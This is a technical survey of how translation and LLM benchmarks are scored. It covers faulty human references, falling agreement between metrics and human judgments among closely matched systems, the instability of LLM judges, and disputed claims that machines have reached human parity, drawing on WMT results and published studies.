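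The organisers then built a better reference. For each passage, they took whichever translation had the fewest penalty points, whether it came from a system or the original reference. The average penalty fell to 0.66, and every reference-based metric agreed better with people, both on single passages and on whole systems. In English–German, where the original reference was already better than any system, the same procedure left agreement on single passages almost unchanged and had mixed effects on system rankings.

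Freitag and colleagues warn that this is cherry-picking, because they used the same human scores to choose the references and to test the metrics. A system translation that became the reference matches it perfectly and is also the one people scored best, so agreement between the metrics and the human scores rises automatically. This circularity was present in German too, but it was stronger in Chinese–English, where the improvement was larger. Only 18 per cent of the new Chinese–English reference came from the original human translation, compared with 53 per cent of the new German one. The German result therefore doesn't rule out circularity as an explanation for the improvement. The comparison between COMET and CometKiwi avoids this problem and is better evidence that the faulty reference did harm.

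### Planted faults

WMT's Chinese–English reference mixed many kinds of error, whereas Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, deliberately added one kind at a time. In the WMT data they examined, annotators had marked at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of reference passages, depending on the language pair.

The researchers began with 705 English passages and professionally corrected translations into German, Chinese and Korean. They damaged each translation in seven ways, then scored the same system outputs against the clean and damaged versions. A metric fails on a passage if the damaged reference gives the output a higher score than the clean one does. Three of the eight metrics they tested use quality estimation and ignore the reference, so only five could fail. The table gives the failure rates for chrF and the two strongest learned metrics.

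| Planted fault | chrF | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Phrases left in English | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Translation into the wrong language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| A neighbouring passage instead of the right one | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| An extra passage added at the end | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| "Not" added or removed | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Names replaced with other names | 98% | 27% | 23% |

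Most faults lowered the scores, as they should. Learned metrics' scores sometimes didn't fall when the reference was in the wrong language, probably because their underlying models represent many languages in a similar way. Swapped names had the most striking effect, raising chrF's score in 98 per cent of passages, by 43 points on average.

The researchers also ranked nine systems with each reference. For five of the seven faults, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. Swapped names changed the order of 6 to 8 pairs under chrF, depending on the language, and 1 to 3 pairs under xCOMET and MetricX-24. Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric they tested reliably detects a wrong name.

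The chrF result is doubtful. Changing a name in a reference should remove a few matching characters and lower the score slightly, but the score rose by 43 points on a 100-point scale. If wrong names were raising the score, the gain should also have been largest in the passages with the most names to swap. It was smallest there, at 32 points, and largest in the passages with the fewest, at 49.

One of the paper's examples suggests another cause. The clean German reference means roughly "When it is charged, I have a running time of about 4 hours." The version with a swapped name reads "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden", or "Weber charged, it lasts about 4 hours". This is a different translation, in which the surname Weber has probably replaced the word "voll" ("fully"). If many of the altered references came from different translations that happened to be closer to the systems' output,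 chrF's scores would rise regardless of the names. The changes in system order could have the same cause. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that metrics reward wrong names, although there is a real risk that a metric will miss one.

Kim and colleagues also looked at errors in references that nobody had planted, using WMT's 2024 English–German data, which has two human translations, A and B. They took the 288 passages in which annotators had found no errors in B, and scored B using A as the reference. B's average chrF score was 59.9 in the 73 passages where A was also free of errors, but 52.2 in the 215 where A had errors, even though B was correct in both groups.

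B's lower chrF scores in the second group may be due to errors in the reference, A, but this check can't separate that effect from the effect of difficult text. B's CometKiwi score, which is computed without A, also fell in the second group, from 0.963 to 0.895. Relative to the spread of scores, that was a larger fall than chrF's. The passages that caused trouble for the first translator were probably harder in general.

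The paper also reports that chrF's correlation with human MQM scores fell from 0.14 to −0.16 when A had errors. This is hard to interpret because B had no marked errors in any of the 288 passages, so it should have had the same perfect MQM score throughout.

### Weak summaries and wrong answer keys

News summarisation has had a similar problem. In 2020, the OpenAI team found that readers preferred the opening sentences of CNN/DailyMail articles to the reference highlights. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired freelance writers to write new summaries of articles from CNN/DailyMail and a second dataset, XSum.

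People rated summaries from instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) above the references that came with the datasets, but they rated the best of these models only about level with the freelancers. A win rate against the original references would therefore have suggested that models had overtaken human writers. The weak references also reduced the agreement between human ratings and overlap metrics such as ROUGE.

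A faulty reference can also mislead a judge that uses it as a guide. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to judge whether answers were correct, and compared their decisions with human labels for 1,200 responses. Some of the questions came from a new set on business and finance. The judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer correctly themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high.

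Correct reference answers written by people increased judges' agreement with people. With these references, a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with people better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with references written by a model. Wrong references reduced agreement. A judge may need a reference most on questions it can't answer, where it is also least able to notice that the reference is wrong.

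### Lost points and easy wins

A mistake in the reference costs correct outputs points when the reference is a target, but usually gives them easy wins when it is an opponent. The effect on a win rate is easy to work out. Let q be the share of items on which the anchor's answer is faulty, w the model's win rate on the sound items, and v its win rate on the faulty ones. Then

win rate = (1 − q) × w + q × v

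Suppose model A is as good as the anchor when the anchor is sound, so w is 50 per cent. The anchor makes mistakes on a fifth of the items, and A wins 90 per cent of the time on those items. A's overall win rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 per cent, and the extra 8 points come entirely from the anchor's mistakes.

If every model gains about equally from those mistakes, the ranking stays the same, but unequal gains can change it. Suppose model B wins 52 per cent of the sound items, slightly more than A, but only 70 per cent of the faulty ones. Its overall win rate is 55.6 per cent, which puts it behind A. This could happen if most of the anchor's mistakes are in arithmetic and A is unusually good at it.

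WMT's poor Chinese–English reference made reference-based metrics less reliable. If systems had instead been scored by how often they beat the reference, good systems would have won easily, and a high win rate would have partly measured one translator's errors.

These easy wins depend on the judge noticing the mistakes. A judge that can't answer the question itself may prefer a confident wrong answer from the anchor to a correct one from the model. In that case v can fall below w, and a faulty anchor would lower the win rate. The judges in *No Free Labels* were weakest on questions they couldn't answer themselves, so switching a benchmark to a new judge can change the size of the error and even its direction.

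## Why do scores that once agreed with people stop agreeing?

A faulty reference distorts scores from the start, but a metric can also agree well with people for years and then stop, even when neither the metric nor the references have changed. Translation researchers have reported such cases since 2006, and there are three main causes. The systems under test may have become so close in quality that the metric's ordinary errors are larger than the differences between them. A new kind of system may have appeared that the metric consistently scores too low or too high. Or the standard of judgment may have shifted because different people or a different model now judge the outputs. All three lower the correlation between scores and judgments, so the correlation alone can't show which is the cause.

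### BLEU and a rule-based system

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared three French–English systems. Two were statistical systems, which learn from large collections of existing translations, and the third was Systran, a commercial system that translated by rules. One statistical system learned from 14 to 15 million words per language of European Parliament proceedings. The other learned from a sixty-fourth of that text, a fraction chosen so that its BLEU score would be close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system for fluency and for how much of the meaning they kept. BLEU ranked Systran last, but the judges rated it far higher than its BLEU score would have led one to expect.

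The likely reason is that the test sentences and their references also came from the Parliament's proceedings. The statistical systems had learned the Parliament's usual phrases and could reproduce them, while Systran could translate a sentence correctly but use different words from the reference.

A second case came from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English systems by NIST, the US standards agency. People rated one of the seven entries best, but BLEU ranked it sixth. One sentence was about an Iranian minister boycotting a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling. The top-rated entry used "will not attend" and "interfering" where the reference had "would boycott" and "meddling", and the two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for meaning. A competing entry garbled the sentence and got 3 and 2, yet it matched slightly more single words and word pairs in the references.

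Six of the seven entries were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts. People liked the seventh best. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced it by choosing among machine-suggested phrases and editing the result. Across the six similar systems, BLEU scores and human ratings of meaning had an R² (the square of the Pearson correlation) of 0.87. Adding the seventh entry lowered it to 0.14.

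Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of similar design, but not for comparing radically different ones. A metric that correlates highly with human judgments on one group of systems may therefore not do so on the next.

### Agreement falls among the best systems

By 2019 most systems at WMT were neural networks, so they differed less in design, but a different problem appeared among the best systems. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, sorted the 22 English–German systems by human score and recalculated BLEU's Pearson correlation with those scores as they removed the weaker systems. The correlation was 0.969 with all 22 systems and below 0.5 with the best 10. With the best 6 or the best 4 it was negative, which means BLEU tended to give the better systems in those groups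 lower scores.

One very poor system, an outlier in both sets of scores, accounted for much of the first correlation. Among most of the other systems, the correlation was about 0.5.

The pattern appeared in 7 of the 18 language pairs. In several others, such as English–Czech, agreement didn't fall sharply, and in English–Chinese it rose as the weaker systems were excluded. Ma and colleagues still concluded that, if the human scores were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems. Metrics that compared meaning as well as wording did better at judging those systems.

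### How a narrower pool lowers the correlation

A correlation can fall in this way even if the metric works exactly as well as before. Suppose that a metric's score for a system equals the system's true quality plus a random error. If true quality has a standard deviation of s across the pool of systems, and the errors have a standard deviation of e, the expected correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

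If a metric's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and the true quality of a varied pool of systems has a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between the metric's scores and true quality is 10 / √109, or about 0.96. If only similar systems remain and the standard deviation of their quality is 2, the correlation falls to 2 / √13, or about 0.55. The errors are the same size in both pools, but in the second they are larger than most of the differences between systems.

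Pairwise accuracy falls too, because more of the pairs in the narrow pool are close in quality. If quality and errors both follow a normal distribution, the metric puts about 91 per cent of pairs in the right order in the varied pool and about 69 per cent in the narrow one. Its accuracy for a gap of a given size is the same in both pools, at about 99 per cent for two systems 10 points apart and about 68 per cent for two systems 2 points apart.

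Errors in the human scores lower the correlation further. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation drops only slightly in the varied pool, to 0.95, but falls to about 0.50 in the narrow pool.

Researchers usually want to compare systems of similar quality, such as last month's model and this month's, or their own system and its strongest competitor. A high correlation between metric scores and human ratings across systems of widely varying quality mostly shows that the metric can tell good systems from bad ones, which people could often do by reading a few sentences.

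### Outliers and small samples

The range effect shrinks a correlation but shouldn't make it negative. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) argued that much of the strange behaviour at WMT in 2019 came from the small number of systems. They kept the pool at a fixed size, rather than repeatedly shrinking it, and moved it up the ranking one place at a time. In German–English, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth. When the top system replaced the fifth, the correlation became −1, which is perfect disagreement.

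Scores can seem to stop agreeing with people by chance alone. If researchers drew four systems at random from the narrow pool in the example above, where the true correlation is 0.55, they would find a negative correlation about one time in six.

Mathur and colleagues also found no consistent link between how good the systems were and how well the metrics agreed with people. In four language pairs, the best systems were close to human quality. As they removed the weaker systems from the comparison, agreement fell in two of these pairs, stayed level in English–Russian and rose in English–Chinese. It also fell in English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality. Agreement seems to depend more on how close the systems are to one another in quality than on how good they are.

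However, at least part of the English–German disagreement came from the style of the reference rather than chance. When Freitag, Grangier and Caswell paraphrased WMT's reference, BLEU no longer reversed people's ranking of any pair among the seven best systems from that contest.

Outliers had a larger effect on the published correlations. To find them, Mathur and colleagues measured how far each system's human score was from the median and divided that distance by a robust measure of spread (1.483 times the median distance). They counted systems with a result above 2.5 as outliers. They used only human scores because removing systems on which a metric disagreed with people would have hidden the metric's mistakes.

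| Language pair | Metric | Correlation, all systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

YiSi-2 compares the meaning of an output with the source text, whereas YiSi-1 compares it with the reference. In English–German, YiSi-2's scores had no relation to the human ones among 20 of the 22 systems. The other two systems were unusual, and YiSi-2's scores separated them from the rest, which made it seem to agree with people almost as well as BLEU did when all 22 were included.

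An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is for the remaining systems. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored a poor system too highly, while in 2005 BLEU had made the opposite error and scored the human-assisted entry too low. Removing such a system raises the correlation but also removes evidence of a real weakness, so a fair report gives the correlation both with and without that system.

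### Choosing between two systems

Researchers more often use a metric to choose between two systems than to rank twenty. Mathur and colleagues checked 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT 2019. Papers at the time commonly reported improvements of 1 or 2 BLEU points, but human judges saw a real improvement in only about half of the pairs with a difference that size. Even with a gap of 3 to 5 points, they found the two systems about equally good in roughly a quarter of pairs. When BLEU showed no significant difference, they still preferred one system in half the pairs.

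Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) had far more data in *To Ship or Not to Ship*. Microsoft had collected 2.3 million human judgments of 4,380 systems between 2018 and 2021. The annotators saw the source text but no reference, so the reference's wording couldn't influence them. The researchers compared two systems only if the same annotators had scored both on the same sentences, which gave 3,344 pairs. They measured each metric's pairwise accuracy on all the pairs and on those where people clearly preferred one system.

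| Pairs of systems | Number | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Very clear human preference (p < 0.001) | 1,176 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 94.6% |
| Less clear preference (p from 0.001 to 0.05) | 541 | 90.6% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| No significant preference | 1,627 | about 70% | about 61% | about 60% |

The last row follows from the researchers' other figures. No metric could do very well on those pairs, because the human order was partly chance. The row above is more informative because people could tell those systems apart. BLEU got about a quarter of those pairs wrong, and COMET less than a tenth. On the clearest cases, the two metrics are only five points apart. An easy pool therefore makes all metrics look good and hides most of the difference between a better metric and a worse one.

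The type of text also mattered. People clearly preferred one system in each of 78 pairs that had translated parliamentary discussions. COMET gave the preferred system the higher score in 93.6 per cent of those pairs, but BLEU did so in only 61.5 per cent. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

### Language models join the translation task

WMT's metrics results from 2022 to 2025 can't be read as a single trend, because the organisers kept changing how they measured agreement with people. They averaged 201 comparisons in 2022, but used only 10 in 2023 and six in 2024. In 2024 they also replaced Pearson correlation with soft pairwise accuracy, which allows for uncertain differences.

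By 2024, many of the translations came from general-purpose language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) tested whether metrics trained on older systems could still judge these translations. They sent only the systems with the best automatic scores to the annotators and left one very weak system out of the calculation, so the range of quality was fairly narrow. The table gives the range of average MQM penalties (lower is better) and the soft pairwise accuracy of three metrics.

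| Language pair | Penalties, best to worst | XCOMET | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 1.58 to 5.07 | 0.905 | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1.22 to 6.60 | 0.890 | 0.813 | 0.740 |
| English–Spanish | 0.12 to 1.52 | 0.791 | 0.778 | 0.512 |

The trained metrics held up well, so a new kind of system doesn't always cause a metric to fail. All three metrics did worst in English–Spanish, where the systems were closest in quality, as the range effect predicts. That result could also have other causes, because the English–Spanish annotators worked for a different company and the trained metrics had no earlier human scores for that language pair. BLEU did so poorly in English–Spanish that it scored below Freitag and colleagues' control program, which received only the source text and so couldn't tell one system's translation from another's. The control program scored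 0.580.

A year later, BLEU agreed with people better than COMET-22 did. At WMT 2025, Lavie and colleagues measured a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.770 for BLEU and 0.709 for COMET-22. They suspected that some developers had tuned their systems to score well on metrics like COMET, so they repeated the calculation without those systems. COMET-22 rose to 0.770, while BLEU barely changed, at 0.769. COMET-22's deficit therefore came mostly from those systems, although the texts were also longer and harder than before and covered more languages.

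Language models also made mistakes that had been rare in earlier systems. Some produced Serbian in the wrong script or standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could identify catastrophic translations, defined as those with a human score below 10 out of 100. Metrics with a good record on ordinary mistranslations did poorly on this test. They were judged by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For English–Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86 per cent, COMET-22 42 per cent and chrF 17 per cent.

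### The human standard can change too

A metric can also stop agreeing with people because the human scores have changed. Part of WMT's 2024 test was speech. The human translators worked from a correct transcript, but the English–Spanish annotators judged the translations against an automatic transcript that contained errors. A translator could therefore lose points for correctly translating a word that the automatic transcript got wrong.

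For English–Spanish, the human translation averaged 2.42 penalty points on speech, compared with 0.20 on news and 0.12 on social media posts. GPT-4 averaged only 0.24 on speech. For Japanese–Chinese, where the annotators had a clean transcript, the human translation and GPT-4 were nearly level, at 3.15 and 3.25. A metric that used the human translation as its reference would have disagreed with the English–Spanish annotators partly because the reference was based on better information than they had, a mismatch Freitag and colleagues hadn't intended.

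### High correlations with Chatbot Arena

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard correlate highly with Chatbot Arena. This is the same kind of evidence that WMT had for BLEU, and it also depends on which models are compared. Length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 can include only models on both the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena leaderboards, and AlpacaEval's leaderboard has included models as far apart in ability as GPT-4 and an academic model from the AlpacaFarm project.

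When Li and colleagues tested 20 leading models, the correlation was 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. If rank correlation behaves much like Pearson correlation, the formula for the range effect can roughly predict how correlation falls as the models become closer in quality. Starting from 0.98, halving the spread of quality in the pool lowers the correlation to 0.93, close to what Li and colleagues found. With a fifth of the original spread, it falls to 0.70, and the benchmark would rank about 75 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 94 per cent in the original pool. The observed drop from 0.98 may have other explanations, since the two tests also used different sets of models. But neither 0.98 nor 0.93 reliably indicates how well a benchmark separates two nearly equal models.

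Later work has found that rankings of close competitors can be unstable. In Yorke's experiment on Arena-Hard 2.0, rerunning the judge was enough to move GPT-4.1 mini by up to four places. The experiment measured how consistent the judge was across runs, so it doesn't show how far the benchmark's ranking of close competitors differs from people's.

*RLBFF* reports a different problem. GPT-4.1, as a judge, and Chatbot Arena's users disagreed so widely about Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-4.1 mini that random error between models of similar quality is unlikely to explain it. A more plausible explanation is that the judge favours models from its own developer, and retesting with the same judge wouldn't correct that.

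### Changing the judge while the answers stay fixed

BLEU always gives the same output the same score, but a language-model judge may not. Developers can also change the judge's instructions or replace it with a newer model. Yorke kept the prompts and both models' answers fixed to isolate the judge's effect.

GPT-4.1 judged the answers under eight sets of instructions, one for each combination of three choices. The judge used either Arena-Hard's usual criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before its verdict or gave the verdict alone. Half the sets also included a note describing the task as coding assistance. Yorke ran all eight at least twice on the same day, with the same version of the model and its randomness setting at zero. In a separate, earlier test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge.

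| Change from the usual setup | Change in score (0–100 scale) | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a rerun | about 1 point | 21.2% |
| Note about coding assistance | 0.5 | 23.3% |
| Accuracy first | 0.5 | 26.9% |
| Verdict without reasoning | 4.1 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.2 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4.0 | 35.0% |

The overall score can stay almost the same even when many individual outcomes change. Switching to Gemini moved the score by only 0.2 points, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on more than a third of the prompts. These changes mostly cancelled out. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results had the same outcome in all 17 runs with GPT-4.1.

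Most of the changes came from close contests. When Yorke reran the usual setup, 43.4 per cent of the prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties changed outcome, compared with about 5 per cent of those with the widest margins. This resembles the range effect, but at the level of single prompts. As a model and its anchor become more alike, more of their contests should be close, so more verdicts should depend on small variations in the judge.

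More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. When GPT-4.1 gave its verdict without reasoning, only 5.6 per cent of outcomes changed on a rerun, but it called a tie on 43.5 per cent of prompts, compared with 18.5 per cent with reasoning. Yorke compared the judges with one another and not with people, so either setup could be closer to what people would say.

A change of half a point may not matter for ranking two models, but it matters more when developers use the individual verdicts, for example as training data or to decide which answers need a safety review. If a developer publishes this year's win rate from a new judge beside last year's from the old one, a difference of four points may come entirely from the change of judge.

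### Finding out which cause is at work

A change in the judge is the easiest cause to test. Researchers can keep a set of old answers and score them again whenever the judge or its instructions change. Because the answers are the same, any change in the scores must come from the judge. The OpenAI summarisation team similarly used repeated comparisons to check whether its human labellers' standards had drifted.

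To test whether correlation fell because the systems are now closer in quality, researchers can group pairs of systems by the difference in their human ratings, as Kocmi and colleagues did. If the metric is as accurate as before on pairs with the same difference, it hasn't become worse, and the new systems are harder to tell apart.

Random error can lower a metric's accuracy at ranking pairs of systems towards 50 per cent, but a bias against a new kind of system can lower it further. Suppose again that the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that a new system is truly 2 points better than an old one. Without bias, the metric ranks the pair correctly about 68 per cent of the time. If it also scores every system of the new kind 5 points too low, it ranks the pair correctly only about 24 per cent of the time. Accuracy well below 50 per cent over many pairs therefore suggests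 a bias.

All of these checks except the test of the judge need fresh human judgments, which are expensive. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes a way to use fewer of them. People score two systems on a small sample of passages, and the metric scores them on both that sample and a much larger one. The gap between the human and metric scores on the small sample is then used to correct the metric's result on the large one. Suppose the metric puts system A ahead by 4 points on 2,000 passages. On another 100 passages, it puts A ahead by 5 points, but people put A ahead by only 2. The metric has overstated A's lead by 3 points there, so the simplest corrected estimate for the large sample is 4 − 3 = 1 point.

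The full method also gives the metric less weight when its scores predict the human scores less well. The share of human work the method saves is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences on the same passages, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25 per cent. Other researchers have developed related methods for win rates. If a metric's agreement with people declines, Gao and colleagues' method saves less work, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as the human sample represents the texts and systems under test.

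## How can anyone tell that a system has beaten its human references?

Fresh human judgments can show whether a metric still works, but they have weaknesses too. These matter most when someone claims that a machine now translates better than a person. Translation researchers have argued over such claims since 2018, mostly about how the comparisons were made, such as who judged the translations and how much of each text they saw.

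### Microsoft claims parity

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as no significant difference between people's scores for a system's translations and their scores for human translations of the same texts. They tested their system on about 2,000 sentences from WMT's 2017 news test set and bought new professional translations of those sentences for comparison. Bilingual crowd workers scored translations of single sentences from 0 to 100. The best version of the system and the professional translations both averaged about 69. The system also scored significantly higher than translations by non-professionals.

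A small study often misses a real difference, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence of equality. Suppose people prefer the human translation 55 per cent of the time. With 200 comparisons, a standard test at the 5 per cent level would miss that preference about seven times in ten, and the researchers could announce parity by Microsoft's definition. With 2,000 comparisons, they would almost always detect it. Microsoft's study was large, so its critics focused on the texts and the judges.

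### Whole documents and original texts

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk replied the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They showed professional translators Microsoft's output next to the professional translation and asked which was better. About half the judgments were on single sentences and half on whole documents. The judges compared both versions with the Chinese when assessing accuracy, but saw only the English when assessing fluency.

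| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The judges leaned towards the machine for accuracy on single sentences, although the gap could have been due to chance. On whole documents, they significantly preferred the human version. If a tie counts as half a win, the machine's win rate for accuracy drops from about 54 per cent on sentences to about 42 per cent on documents, although the same system produced the translations in both cases. A judge who sees only one sentence can't notice that a company's name changes two paragraphs later. For fluency, the judges preferred the human version on both sentences and documents. The machine won less often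 on documents, but most of the wins it lost became ties.

Antonio Toral and colleagues raised a different objection in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). About half of the Chinese sentences in the test set had been translated from English, so the systems were translating them back. Such text, called translationese, is usually easier for a machine to translate than original writing. Judges ranked the human translations significantly above the Microsoft system's on sentences first written in Chinese, but found no significant difference on the rest. Judges who were professional translators agreed with one another more often than non-experts did, and separated human from machine translations more clearly. The professional translations Microsoft used also contained important errors, which made them easier to match.

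These objections didn't refute every claim of parity. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral re-examined three language pairs from WMT 2019 with more context and more proficient judges, and without the reference translation that some of the original judges had seen. The claims for English–Russian and German–English failed, but the claim of parity for English–German held up.

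### Professional annotators reverse the crowd's ranking

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google re-evaluated ten of the best WMT 2020 entries for English–German and ten for Chinese–English, including human translations. Professional translators, who could see the whole document, marked errors under MQM.

For English–German, the professionals gave the two ordinary human translations average penalties of 0.75 and 0.91 points, and the best machine system 2.02. WMT's own raters had placed two machine systems above one of those human translations. The two groups differed even more on a third human version, a paraphrase of the kind that had made BLEU more reliable. WMT's raters had put it last of the ten, but the professionals put it third, with 1.41 points, ahead of every machine. Inexperienced raters seem to prefer translations that follow the source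 closely, perhaps because these are easier to check, and this preference puts skilled human translators at a disadvantage.

MQM differs from WMT's older method in both its raters and its procedure, so the reversal alone doesn't show which one caused it. To help separate the two, the team also had professionals and crowd workers rate the translations on a simple seven-point scale. Professionals using this scale also rated the human translations highest, which suggests that their expertise mattered more than the error-marking. *Experts, Errors, and Context* reports that some learned metrics agreed with the expert scores better than the crowd workers did.

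### Human references at WMT from 2022 to 2024

WMT's annotators score the human reference alongside the competing systems, so each year's results show how it ranks against them. Kim and colleagues collected these ranks from the MQM evaluations. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference came first in 5 of 6 language pairs. The exception was Chinese–English, where the reference was faulty and came 12th of 16.

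In 2024 the human reference did not rank first in any of the three language pairs. It ranked 2nd of 15 in Japanese–Chinese and 8th of 15 in English–Spanish. English–German had two references, which ranked 6th and 9th of 19. English–German is the only pair with results from all three years, and its better reference had ranked first in both earlier years.

WMT's main report for 2024 gives a very different impression. Kocmi and colleagues wrote that human references were in the winning cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs, but their results tables show 8. The winning cluster is the group of top entries that significance tests can't cleanly separate.

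Much of the conflict comes from counting different things. A reference can be in the winning cluster without having the best score, as happened in English–German and Japanese–Chinese. The English–German cluster held 13 of the 19 entries, with penalties from 1.6 to 2.8 points, so a place in it meant little. The other nine pairs in the main report used ESA, and the winning cluster included the human reference in six of them. Kim and colleagues' count leaves out eight of these nine pairs because they had no MQM scores.

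The disagreement over English–Spanish is real, because annotators scored it under both methods. Under ESA, the human reference was alone in first place, with 95.3 to the best machine's 93.4, but under MQM it was eighth. A likely reason is that in the speech part of the test, the MQM annotators worked from the faulty automatic transcript, while the ESA annotators watched the video and could hear the speaker. Different people did the two evaluations, which may also have contributed.

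### Harder texts in 2025

For 2025, WMT's organisers chose harder texts. They used a program to estimate, from the source alone, how difficult each document would be to translate, and kept the most difficult news, speech and social media texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the 15 language pairs that had a human reference, the reference was in the winning cluster in six and had the highest score in all six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored it in the other nine.

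The human reference ranked first in both language pairs that used MQM, Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, but in only 4 of the 13 that used ESA. In 2024, ESA had seemed to favour human translators more than MQM did. The reversal suggests that neither method favours them in general.

Eight language pairs appeared in both years. The table gives ESA scores out of 100, except for Japanese–Chinese, which has MQM penalties.

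| Language pair | Human, 2024 | Best machine, 2024 | Human, 2025 | Best machine, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–Ukrainian | 92.7 | 93.0 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| English–Czech | 92.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English–Icelandic | 93.1 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 91.8 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English–Russian | 89.2 | 89.1 | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
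| English–Chinese | 89.4 | 89.6 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Japanese–Chinese | −1.5 | −1.4 | −3.5 | −4.4 |

The human reference lost ground to the best machine in four language pairs and gained in the other four, although the gain in English–Ukrainian was tiny. If machines were steadily overtaking translators, the reference should have lost ground in almost every pair. The organisers picked harder texts to challenge machines, which may have helped the human translators in some languages.

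The largest change was in English–Russian, where the human reference went from 0.1 points ahead to 12.9 behind. Better machines could explain part of this, but so could a weaker translation, because the quality of a reference can depend a lot on which agency the sponsor hired. When the organisers checked the new references for 2024 with a GPT-4-based metric, the Russian and Hindi ones scored worst. The Russian agency improved its work, and the revised translations came first. The Hindi agency insisted that its translations were flawless, and annotators later placed them in the third cluster.

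Kocmi and colleagues add that WMT's translations don't necessarily get the editing that a published novel or a sworn legal translation does. A system that outscores WMT's translations has beaten one agency's work under ordinary commercial conditions. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't show much about how the system compares with the best translators.

Some of the 2025 wins are also weaker than they look. In English–Maasai, Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6. The difference was statistically significant, but both translations were close to unusable by the annotators' standards. On passages that every annotator scored, the correlation between annotators was only 0.17 for English–Maasai and 0.23 for English–Chinese, where the human reference came 11th. Czech–German and English–Czech, where Gemini also won, each had a single annotator.

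The 2026 contest may not add to this record. In its plans for that year's evaluation task, WMT said that any references would be machine translations that either people had corrected or a program had selected and checked. A high rank for such a text would be weak evidence of how an independent human translator compares with machines.

### Accurate machines and fluent people

All these rankings reduce a translation to one number. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, asked whether a single number leaves something out. They gave 13 professional translators with degrees in linguistics or translation a set of English–Russian translations from WMT 2024, produced by seven leading systems and the human translator. The professionals marked errors and rated their severity on a five-point scale, then gave each passage separate scores for accuracy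 and fluency, from 1 to 100.

They also took longer, with a median of 6.3 minutes for each translation of a passage, compared with 34 seconds in WMT's own evaluation. They found 4.66 errors per passage, while WMT's annotators had found 0.65. They marked 90 per cent of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators had marked only 21 per cent of theirs.

The next table compares the human translation with the two strongest systems. All the figures come from the same annotations.

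| How the annotations become a score | Human | Dubformer | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 80.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Fluency (higher is better) | 87.1 | 84.1 | 78.8 |
| Average of accuracy and fluency | 83.94 | 83.87 | 80.60 |
| MQM-style penalty (lower is better) | 9.38 | 8.21 | 9.27 |
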